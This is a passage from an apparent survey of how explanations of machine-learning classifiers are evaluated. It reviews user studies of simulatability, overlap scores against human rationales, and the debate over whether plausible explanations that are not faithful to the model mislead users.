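In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four methods for explaining real image classifiers, using 19 studies with 950 participants. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps. Grad-CAM explains an existing network, whereas BagNet is itself a classifier, and its heat maps determine its answer. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photograph with small patches from training images, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree.

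In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, they accepted 72 per cent of the correct predictions and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. Across the four methods, they accepted between 54 and 67 per cent of the wrong predictions about birds. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed to participants' trust.

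In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Participants using Grad-CAM scored 71 per cent on photographs of birds that the model had classified correctly. On those it had misclassified, where a warning would have been most useful, they scored 26 per cent, no better than chance.

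The BagNet results show particularly clearly that a faithful explanation can be hard to interpret. BagNet always predicts the class with the most strongly activated heat map, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four maps to identify its prediction. They succeeded half the time when BagNet identified the bird correctly and 30 per cent of the time when it didn't. The maps determined the output, but those for the leading classes looked too similar for people to tell apart.

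ProtoTree failed in another way. People could follow the steps of its tree but could not see the resemblances between image patches on which each step relied. Participants scored 86.5 per cent on questions about a simple decision tree, so they understood the format, but they did no better than chance at judging whether ProtoTree's predictions were correct. The model's scores for how closely two image patches matched had a correlation of only 0.06 with participants' own ratings.

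Participants also rated their own understanding of the method. The average rating was 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. It fell to 3.5 once they saw their scores. Several wrote that they had done worse than they expected, and nobody wrote that they had done better.

### Forward simulation and leaked answers

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output, which tests their understanding directly. Someone who understands how the model decides should be able to predict its decisions, including its mistakes. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input.

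In the original version of forward simulation, people predicted a model's output for a case after seeing an explanation of that same case. Many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for instance, displays the model's predicted probability, which a reader can copy without understanding the explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids this. Thirty-two students with some training in computing or statistics studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again, without any explanations of those inputs. The researchers chose test cases on which the model was right half the time, so someone who always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. Participants had to answer every question, because a method that covers only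 a few cases would otherwise look better than it is.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. When both kinds of simulation were combined, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71 per cent. A method that compares each case with a typical training example raised accuracy by almost 10 points in counterfactual simulation. No other improvement was statistically significant. The study included 20 such comparisons on overlapping data, so chance could plausibly explain one of the two successes. The margins of error were also wide enough to hide real benefits from the other methods.

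One of their film reviews shows that a very readable explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor explains a prediction with a rule that nearly guarantees it, and here the rule was the single word "bittersweet". The researchers then changed several words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary", and asked people whether the prediction would change. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the changed review. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers were correct.

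Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings didn't predict whether participants would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Explanations that combined several methods were among the best rated but didn't clearly improve accuracy. A questionnaire about explanation quality therefore can't replace testing whether people answer correctly.

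Leaks are harder to avoid when explanations are written in sentences, because a good reason usually implies its conclusion. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a language model as the reader and counted an explanation as leaking if the model could predict the answer from it alone. By this measure, about 85 per cent of human explanations leaked in one set of commonsense questions and about 97 per cent in Camburu and colleagues' collection of sentence pairs. The researchers were trying to separate the benefit of a stated answer from the benefit of the reasoning, and didn't treat leaking as a fault in itself.

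To do this, the researchers sort the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups. Within each group, they subtract the reader's accuracy without explanations from the accuracy with them, and then average the two results:

LAS = ½ × (gain on non-leaking explanations + gain on leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent, while the other ten lower it from 60 to 50. The overall gain is 35 percentage points, but LAS is only 15, because it gives the ten non-leaking explanations as a group the same weight as the 90 leaking ones.

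### Why simulation also depends on faithfulness

A reader can fail a simulation test because the explanation is hard to follow or because it is false. The film classifier from the earlier example shows both. Suppose readers have studied one of its three explanations and must now predict its output for "Dull Spielberg film". The weights sum to 1.5, so the classifier gives a probability of 0.818 that the review is positive. Readers of explanation A, which highlights "Spielberg", have good reason to predict a positive review. Explanation B, which highlights "superb", fails because it is unfaithful. Its readers don't learn that the name has an effect, so they will probably base their prediction on "dull". Explanation C, the full table, contains the weights they need, but it may fail because readers have to find the right rows among 30,000.

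In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) separated these causes by training a machine-learning model, called an agent, to do the participants' task with the same information. If the agent succeeds, the explanation contains what the task requires, so if people do worse, that must have another cause.

One experiment tested whether an agent and human participants could use explanations to predict if a model's output would rise when a particular feature increased. With LIME explanations, the agent reached 94.5 per cent accuracy after training on 16 examples, while people who had practised on 15 averaged 69.4 per cent. With SHAP explanations, the agent reached no more than 65 per cent even after 1,000 examples, and people did no better than guessing. The LIME explanations therefore contained the information needed, but many people couldn't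 extract it. The SHAP explanations contained little that was relevant to this question, though their scores might still have been accurate about something else.

The agent also scored 100 per cent with LIME in forward simulation, compared with 81.9 per cent for Hase and Bansal's students. That gap is harder to interpret because the agent saw LIME's explanation of each case it had to predict, whereas the students in the forward test did not. Answers leaked through the explanations may account for some of the agent's advantage.

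### Utility and the experiments of Colin and colleagues

The largest of these simulation experiments is in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022). They collected responses from 1,150 people and analysed those from 723 who passed their attention checks. Hase and Bansal had tested the same people before and after showing them explanations, so practice could have contributed to any improvement. Colin and colleagues assigned different people to each condition instead.

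In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They could look back at the studied examples during the test, so the task didn't depend on memory. One group saw no explanations. Six other groups saw heat maps from six different methods while studying, but not during the test. An eighth group saw heat maps of the parts of an image that tend to catch the eye, computed without reference to the model. This control tested whether any coloured map would help by making people pay closer attention.

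The researchers define the usefulness of a method after K examples as

Utility-K = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

where accuracy means agreement with the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility score combines the results from the three sessions.

The three tasks represent different reasons for wanting an explanation:

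- **Finding a bias.** A classifier told huskies from wolves by looking at the background, such as snow or grass. Participants had to discover this.
- **Learning an expert's strategy.** A classifier distinguished two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape.
- **Understanding failures.** A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

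| Explanation shown while studying | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM did best on the huskies and wolves. Its users correctly predicted the model's output 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of the time in the three sessions, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent for people without explanations. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on the leaves, but no method helped on the foxes.

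Because Utility is a ratio, scores from different tasks can't be compared directly. Saliency users averaged about 85 per cent on the leaves, slightly more than the 82 per cent that Grad-CAM users averaged on the huskies and wolves. Saliency still has the lower Utility, since people without explanations already scored 75 per cent on the leaves and had less room to improve.

The best method also depended on which image features the model used. The appendix to *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* suggests that Saliency, which scores individual pixels, breaks a large background into confusing specks but picks out the fine veins and edges of a leaf. Grad-CAM highlights coarse patches, which suit large backgrounds better than fine details. Overall, the study found no link between how long users took and how useful the explanations were. On the leaf task, for example, Grad-CAM users finished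 in about 155 seconds and Saliency users in about 213, but Saliency had the higher Utility.

### Whether faithfulness scores predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues compared Utility with Deletion, a standard faithfulness score from an erasure test that removes the most important pixels first. The two were at most weakly related, possibly negatively. Some of the least useful methods had some of the best Deletion scores. Faithfulness scores also did not explain why every method was useless on the foxes. Two other measures, Insertion and μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better.

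This is strong evidence against using these scores to choose an explanation for people, but much weaker evidence against faithfulness itself. All three scores come from altering the image and measuring the model's response, so they can share the weaknesses of erasure tests, including their dependence on what replaces the missing pixels. The comparison also covers only six methods, and only two tasks in which any of them helped.

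The control maps are the best evidence that faithfulness still matters. They looked like explanations but contained no information about the model, and they never helped significantly. An explanation seems to need some connection to the model to be useful, even if a better score on an erasure test doesn't make it more useful.

Colin and colleagues propose that heat maps fail when people need to know which feature the model used as well as where it was in the image. A patch over a fox's ear doesn't reveal whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The regions were more alike in the fox task than for most of the maps in the other tasks, and Utility fell as similarity rose. They suggest that heat maps may stop helping beyond some level of similarity. But in their results, Integrated Gradients had a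 higher similarity score on the leaves (0.411) than on the foxes (0.388) and still helped people significantly with the leaves, so similarity may contribute to failure without there being a fixed limit.

The simplicity of the maps explained little more about how useful they were. The researchers estimated each map's complexity by how well it compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the leaf results were inconclusive, and complexity didn't account for the failure on the foxes.

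Kim and colleagues also found that automatic scores poorly predicted how people used Grad-CAM. However, those scores measured how well a heat map located the object in the picture, not whether the map was faithful.

### User studies from 2026

Newer studies use simulation to test explanations that language models write. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict a "robot's" yes-or-no answers. Participants saw its answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Seeing the robot's explanation of its original answer made their predictions more accurate. This result is more encouraging than most from 2020 and 2022, but it concerns written reasons, so it doesn't overturn the findings about heat maps.

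Hong and Roth gave the same prediction task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model already predicted better without explanations, so it had less room to improve. The size of the benefit also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. The measured benefit of an explanation therefore depends partly on the reader and the test.

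*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for a bird classifier, treats predicting the model's answer and naming the bird as separate tasks. A participant who correctly predicts the model's mistake succeeds only at predicting the model. For the paper's own method, confidence averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones on a four-point scale. People's sense that they understand can therefore be informative, although a difference in averages is compatible with many confident mistakes.

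Because human studies are slow and expensive, many researchers now use language models as readers instead. Sun trains an agent with the same architecture as the model it must predict, and lets it see the explanations during the test. Such an agent may find patterns that people would miss. It might also predict well without learning anything from the explanation, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language-model readers can do this. Comparing the reader's accuracy with and without the explanation helps detect the problem.

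Replacing the human reader with a language model also changes what the test measures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats improved prediction as evidence that an explanation is faithful. Explanations from every model it studied improved predictions on average, but those from several models made predictions worse on one dataset of moral dilemmas. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) also uses simulation accuracy to measure faithfulness, and scores fluency and relevance separately. A language model assigns those scores too, so they are at best an estimate of what a person would understand.

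## Human agreement, or how closely an explanation matches what people would say

Researchers calculate human agreement by comparing an explanation with a human rationale, the words or regions that annotators marked earlier as the reason for the correct answer. Measuring plausibility directly requires a reader to judge how convincing each explanation is.

Readers can judge human agreement in several ways. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), participants saw two copies of a film review with different sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the review's classification as positive or negative, or answered "Equal", and gave a reason. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes a test of software that assigns diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries. A clinician read a code and four short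 extracts from the summary, and rated each extract as informative or not. Neither task required readers to know how the model reached its answer.

Overlap with a rationale takes less work to measure, because annotators mark their rationales once and researchers can then score any number of explanations against them. But high overlap doesn't guarantee that an explanation is convincing. Suppose an annotator marks "not a dull moment" as the reason a review is positive, and a model highlights only "dull moment". The model has highlighted half of the annotator's words, but no reader would accept "dull moment" as a reason for calling the review positive.

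### How researchers collect human rationales

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets with human rationales and proposed a common set of scores. The tasks include classifying film reviews, checking claims against source texts, and reading reports of clinical trials to find out whether a treatment changed an outcome. The rationales are whole sentences in most of the datasets but shorter passages in the film reviews.

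Rationales depend partly on the annotators' instructions. In Camburu and colleagues' collection of sentence pairs, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence if it implied the second, and at least one word in each if the two contradicted each other. If the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, they could highlight words only in the second. A model that relied on the first sentence of such a pair would therefore score lower on human agreement, regardless of why it relied on that sentence.

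A rationale also has to contain enough evidence to justify the answer, but not necessarily all of it. An annotator may stop after marking two sentences of praise in a review that contains ten. A model that highlights the other eight has no overlap with the rationale, although its evidence is just as good. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the supporting evidence in some of the test data.

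### Overlap scores

Intersection over union (IoU), a score borrowed from computer vision, divides the number of words that both highlights contain by the number that at least one contains. Token F1 combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model highlighted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

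The film review from the earlier example reads "Superb Spielberg film, dull ending". If the human rationale is "superb", the scores are:

| Model's highlight | IoU | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Spielberg" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: "superb" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Superb Spielberg" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.667 |
| The whole review | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.333 |

Explanation A scores zero on human agreement, even though it marks the word that decided the classifier's output. Despite its perfect sufficiency score in the erasure tests, marking the whole review also scores badly, because four of the review's five words are not in the human rationale.

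When an explanation gives each word a score instead of simply marking some of them, researchers compare rankings. Average precision ranks the words from highest to lowest score, records the precision up to each word that the annotator marked, and averages the recorded values. (DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same.) The classifier's true weights put "Spielberg" first and "superb", the only word in the rationale, second, so the average precision is 0.5. Any ranking with "superb" first scores 1.0, and a random ranking of the five words scores 0.457 on average. A perfectly accurate list of the classifier's weights therefore scores barely better than chance.

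The choice of score can change which model appears to agree more with people. *Why do you think that?* (2020) compares models that select part of a text as the reason for their answer. On film reviews, one model had a token F1 of 32.2 per cent and another had 14.5. The order reversed on a stricter score, which counts a highlighted passage only if its IoU with a human one exceeds 0.5. The first model scored 1.2 per cent and the second 7.5. The first model probably picked out scattered words inside the human passages without covering much of any passage. It was also better at classifying the reviews, scoring 92 per cent against 86.

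### Why a single rationale is a weak standard

Annotators often mark different words. DeYoung and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.85 for checking claims, 0.71 for film reviews and 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, which they describe as substantial agreement or better. But for the reviews and the yes-or-no questions, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own vote, so two people working independently would probably agree less. On the yes-or-no questions, the average annotator had a token F1 of 0.617 against the majority, so a model that scores 0.6 matches the majority about as well as a person does.

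Some disagreement arises because a question can have several good answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that different language models can give equally valid explanations of the same answer, and that people perceive them differently. Its example is the equation 2x + 5 = 15, which one person might solve by subtracting 5 and then halving both sides, and another by halving everything first. Both explanations are correct, but neither would overlap much with a recorded version of the other.

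People also want different explanations depending on what they know and need. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* notes that an expert may find an explanation plausible when a layperson does not. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers may want a detailed explanation for safety reasons but whose driver has no time to read one. It concludes that no single set of correct explanations could serve every situation.

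The most serious problem is that a human rationale explains the correct answer, and the model may have given a different one. *Why do you think that?* includes a positive film review that the model classified as negative. The small film classifier similarly misclassifies "Dull Spielberg film" as positive. An annotator would label this review negative and mark "dull". An explanation of the classifier's output that also marks "dull" gets a perfect overlap score, even though "dull" was the one word that counted against that output. An explanation that marks "Spielberg", the word that produced the output, scores zero.

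A model can reach a correct answer in a way people don't expect. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) stresses that the human knowledge behind agreement scores is independent of the model. An image classifier might recognise objects by their texture, or rely on accidental features of its training data. Faithful explanations of that classifier would score badly because they wouldn't match what people expect.

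### Six arguments for making agreement a goal

Despite these problems, agreement is a common way to evaluate explanation methods. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) criticize the use of plausibility to judge explanations. Researchers usually measure plausibility by overlap, so the criticism applies to agreement too. An earlier version of the paper reported that 68 of 181 papers with quantitative evaluations used plausibility, and the May 2025 revision lowers the count to 62, or about a third. The papers come from *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of research presented at 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020. That review treats an explanation's fit with people's beliefs and its truth about the model as separate properties, and warns against conflating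 them.

Jin and colleagues dispute a common reason for pursuing plausibility, which is that people give plausible explanations, so machines should imitate them. They argue that people value a plausible explanation because they assume it expresses how the speaker decided and that its conclusion is likely to be true. Nothing in the design of current explanation methods ensures that either assumption holds. Imitating the style of human explanations without meeting these assumptions takes advantage of the listener's trust.

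Researchers also take plausible explanations as a sign that a model has learned the features people use, which might make it more reliable. Jin and colleagues accept that such learning is valuable, but object to crediting the explanation method for an improvement in the model. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there and cannot change it. If researchers keep the model fixed and choose whichever method produces the most plausible explanations, they change the explanations without improving the model.

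Faithfulness is the proper measure of transparency, and how well an explanation matches human expectations is independent of how well it matches the model. This is the reply to the argument from transparency, which holds that a plausible explanation lets people see how the model works.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people make sense of an explanation by connecting it to what they already believe, so an explanation must be plausible before it can be intelligible. Jin and colleagues offer a counterexample in which a classifier distinguishes bees from flies. People immediately understand a highlight on a part of the insect they would have used themselves, but a highlight on an unexpected part puzzles them. They can also understand the unexpected highlight if a sentence describes the feature it marks and links it to the answer. Plausible features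 are therefore not the only route to understanding, and researchers who optimise for them may neglect the alternatives. The example refutes the claim that an explanation must cite expected features. It is less effective against the weaker claim that readers need some connection to what they know, since the added sentence supplies one.

The argument from trust is that people will trust a system more if its explanations convince them. Jin and colleagues agree that a plausible explanation increases trust in the prediction it accompanies, but deny that trust in single predictions leads to trust in the system. They draw on theories of trust between people, in which lasting trust depends on being able to predict how the other person will behave. Users who accept wrong predictions because of plausible but misleading explanations will eventually stop trusting the system. On this view, an explanation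 should increase trust when the prediction is right and reduce it when the prediction is wrong.

The remaining argument is that convincing explanations help people and models make better decisions together, and Jin and colleagues answer it mathematically.

### When a person and a model outperform either alone

Let h be the accuracy of a person working alone, m the accuracy of the model and t their accuracy as a team. For each case, the person either accepts the model's prediction or decides without it. R is the share of the model's right predictions that the person accepts, and W is the share of its wrong predictions that the person accepts. The team is right when the person accepts a right prediction, or rejects a prediction and then decides correctly:

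t = mR + h × [1 − mR − (1 − m)W]

If an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is right, the person accepts right and wrong predictions equally often, so R = W. The formula then reduces to a weighted average of m and h, which means the team can't outperform its better member, however convincing the explanations are.

To do so, the team has to meet one of two conditions:

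- If h ≥ m, then R > kW.
- If m > h, then R > kW + (m − h) / (m(1 − h)).

In both, k = h(1 − m) / (m(1 − h)).

Both conditions require R to be greater than W, so explanations of right predictions have to be more convincing than explanations of wrong ones. Suppose the person is right 80 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent. If the person accepts 90 per cent of all predictions, right or wrong, the team's accuracy is 89 per cent, slightly below the model's. If the person still accepts 90 per cent of the right predictions but only 40 per cent of the wrong ones, the team reaches 93 per cent. If every explanation were so convincing that the person accepted every prediction, the team's accuracy would fall back to 90 per cent, the same as the model's alone.

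The result depends on the simplifying assumptions that people accept or reject a model's prediction based on how plausible its explanation is, and that they are as accurate on the cases where they reject the model as on any others. In practice, a doctor may reject a wrong prediction because she recognises the disease, whatever the explanation looks like. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not simply choose between the model's judgment and their own.

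Their own measurements suggest that current methods are far from giving a reliable warning of error. In an earlier study of two medical imaging tasks, they found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. In another, which covered 16 explanation methods on brain tumour scans, they found a weak correlation, around 0.3 to 0.4, between plausibility and the quality of the prediction.

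### Experiments on misleading explanations

Jin and colleagues call an explanation misleading if it is highly plausible but accompanies a prediction that is probably wrong. To test whether doctors are more likely to accept a prediction when its explanation is plausible, they reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours in 25 brain scans. The doctors made their own judgment, saw the model's prediction and a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated how closely the map matched their clinical judgment, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed.

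The researchers conclude that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a prediction. They adjusted for how easy each scan was, but apparently not for the doctor's initial judgment. A doctor who had already reached the model's diagnosis would tend to accept the prediction and approve of a map that supported it. Agreement with the model could therefore have caused some of the difference in ratings, rather than the other way around.

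A second analysis compared the 16 explanation methods on 370 test cases, using a tumour outline drawn by people as the human rationale. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a higher percentage of misleading explanations, and the correlation was strong. This follows almost directly from the definition. The model's predictions are the same whichever method explains them, so a method that makes all its explanations more plausible also does so for the wrong predictions. The analysis is still a useful warning to anyone who chooses a method by its average overlap score, because that average doesn't show how many convincing explanations accompany errors. The analysis doesn't measure how often such explanations deceive people. The methods also differed in faithfulness, though Jin and colleagues saw the same tendency among five that were similarly faithful.

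### Agreement as a diagnostic and as a training signal

Many researchers still regard agreement as desirable. Dembinsky and colleagues include it among the properties an explanation should have, because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that users may benefit more from an explanation that suits their situation than from one that reproduces the algorithm in detail. The study's participants never asked how the algorithm worked, and one wanted "concrete examples, not theoretical explanations". This is good evidence about the form of explanation people prefer, but it doesn't suggest that they would be content with false reasons. The paper keeps fidelity to the underlying evidence as a separate requirement.

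A stronger defence is that disagreement can expose a flawed model. If a faithful explanation shows that the word "Spielberg" decided a model's rating of a film, a developer can spot the problem because the explanation overlaps little with the human rationale. Jin and colleagues want researchers to use plausibility to find errors or biases, and to judge an explanation method by how well low plausibility coincides with them. They cite a test on chest X-rays in which a model had learned a misleading signal, and only two of six explanation methods responded strongly to it. A developer who relied on one of the other four could easily have missed the flaw.

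Developers who find such a flaw can try to correct it by training the model on human rationales. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) added a second training objective that rewards the model for associating the annotator's rationale with the correct class more strongly than it does random words from the same text. They varied the weight of this objective and looked for versions of the model that improved agreement without losing much accuracy.

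The researchers tested three models on hate speech, tweets and film reviews. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the version they selected agreed better with human rationales, with precision-recall scores 0.39 to 6.96 percentage points higher. Accuracy rose slightly in five combinations, fell by less than one point in three, and fell by 9.35 points in the other, a word-count model of hate speech. The researchers chose these versions by looking at the test results, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Agreement on film reviews was still very low, at about 11 to 13 per cent.

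Training can have a larger effect when a model selects its own evidence. On a claim-checking task in *Why do you think that?*, supervision with human rationales raised one model's IoU-based agreement score from 75.6 to 87.3 per cent, but its task score only from 90.1 to 90.7.

Training for agreement has also drawn an ethical objection. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that making a system convincing is a different goal from the user's, which is to know whether to believe it. Resck and colleagues reply that they change how the model decides and leave the explanation method as it was, so it reports the new reasoning. Jin and colleagues draw the same distinction with their telescope analogy, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

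The reply works only if the explanation method is faithful both before and after training. Resck and colleagues used LIME and SHAP and checked them with erasure tests, in which sufficiency usually improved and comprehensiveness usually fell slightly. They did not ask people to judge the new explanations, arguing that this would repeat the annotators' work. But annotators choose words without seeing the model's explanation, so although the experiment shows that agreement improved, it does not show whether readers would find the explanations more convincing.

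Human rationales may also be a poor use of annotators' time. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 87,252 pathology reports to identify where a cancer started. They then added either 96,679 human rationales or the same number of extra reports to the training data.

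| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| Reports and additional reports | 0.903 | 0.908 |

Additional reports helped both models more than rationales did, and rationales only slightly improved the overlap between the models' explanations and human ones. When the researchers added a few rationales for ten common cancers, overall performance generally fell. The comparison is somewhat unequal, since a rationale averaged about 14 words and a report nearly 600. Specialists had also written rationales only where they disagreed with an automatic diagnosis, so the examples were not typical. Even so, Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if the aim is accuracy.

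### How laypeople and experts decide whether to trust a model

An expert who knows what a good reason looks like can notice when an explanation differs from it. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether this knowledge also makes experts overlook faithfulness. They gave 22 computer science students and 22 doctors three tasks: telling male monarch butterflies from females, monarchs from a similar species, and pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays.

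The researchers controlled who was an expert in each task. They taught only the students to tell the butterflies' sexes apart, and taught both groups to distinguish the species. They gave no training in reading X-rays, which the doctors already knew how to do. For each task, participants saw four images, each with a heat map supposedly from a different model, and said whether they would recommend that model. The map marked either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part. A score next to the map indicated that the explanation was either very faithful (about 0.95) or very unfaithful (about 0.05), and participants had learned beforehand what the score meant. The models and explanations were invented, and participants believed that every model was 97 per cent accurate.

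Answers ranged from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table gives the average change in this trust score for two of the tasks. An explanation is aligned if its heat map marks the relevant part.

| Change in the explanation | Butterfly sex: lay doctors | Butterfly sex: trained students | X-rays: lay students | X-rays: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned to aligned, when faithful | −0.10 | +1.50* | +0.23 | +1.81* |
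| Unaligned to aligned, when unfaithful | +0.25 | +1.05* | 0 | +1.11* |
| Unfaithful to faithful, when aligned | +0.45 | +0.50 | +0.32 | +0.82 |
| Unfaithful to faithful, when unaligned | +0.80* | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark significant results. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014. The paper prints 0.0001, but the marked results fit 0.0014.

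The experts responded reasonably to faithful explanations, since a faithful heat map on the wrong part of the lung is a good reason to reject a model. But an unfaithful map gives almost no information about the model, so it shouldn't matter which part of the lung it marks. The doctors still trusted models 1.11 points more when an unfaithful map marked the right place. One said it mattered "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which an unfaithful map can't show. The trained students made the same mistake with butterflies, so the cause seems to be knowledge of the subject rather than medical training in particular.

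The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four relevant tests was significant, and it wasn't one of the two on X-rays. The students looking at X-rays may have had no clear basis for deciding. The results also don't prove that experts ignore faithfulness. Doctors trusted an aligned explanation 0.82 points more when it was also faithful, and this difference narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold.

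Participants also saw a single score for how faithful each explanation was, which users of real systems rarely get. The unfaithful maps swayed the doctors even though they could see this score.

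## How an explanation can meet one criterion and fail another

Treating each criterion as a yes-or-no question gives eight combinations. All three criteria are matters of degree with no agreed passing mark, but the film classifier is simple enough to give a clear example of each combination. As before, "Spielberg" has a weight of +2.0, "superb" +0.5 and "dull" −0.5, and the human rationale is "superb". Some examples explain the output for the earlier review, "Superb Spielberg film, dull ending", and others explain the output for a shorter one, "Superb film".

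| Faithful | Interpretable | Agrees with people | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "superb" highlighted in "Superb film" |
| Yes | Yes | No | Explanation A: "Spielberg" highlighted in the usual review |
| Yes | No | Yes | Explanation C, all 30,000 weights, for "Superb film" |
| Yes | No | No | Explanation C for the usual review |
| No | Yes | Yes | Explanation B: "superb" highlighted in the usual review |
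| No | Yes | No | "film" highlighted in the usual review |
| No | No | Yes | All 30,000 weights, but with "Spielberg" set to 0, for the usual review |
| No | No | No | All 30,000 weights, shuffled so that they belong to the wrong words |

Explanation B is unfaithful for the review it explains, but the same one-word highlight would be faithful for "Superb film", where "superb" supplies the entire sum of 0.5.

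Real explanation methods do make mistakes like highlighting "film". In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) explained a language model's output for a film review containing the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive". They used a gradient method, which scores each word by how strongly a small change to it would affect the result. The method selected "a" and ignored the adjectives. They then kept only the selected words and measured how much of the original prediction remained. All 50 random selections of the same size preserved at least as much.

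The hardest combinations to find examples for are the two in which an explanation agrees with people who can't understand it. The examples in the table work only because software calculates the agreement. For the usual review, the table of weights with "Spielberg" set to 0 implies a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.881, so it is wrong about the classifier. Yet it ranks "superb" above the review's other words, which gives it a perfect average precision of 1.0. A reader given 30,000 rows couldn't say whether she shared the classifier's reasons, because she couldn't find them. If the same readers judged both interpretability and agreement, these two combinations would have no examples. There could still be examples if different readers judged each criterion, since a diagnosis in technical language may match what specialists would say but mean nothing to the patient.

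It is hard to show that an explanation of a real neural network is faithful, because any such claim depends on an indirect test. Showing that an explanation is unfaithful takes much less evidence.

### A label hidden in the pattern of highlighting

In the two-module design described earlier, a selector highlights a few words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlight faithful because the predictor has no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes two ways such a highlight can still mislead people.

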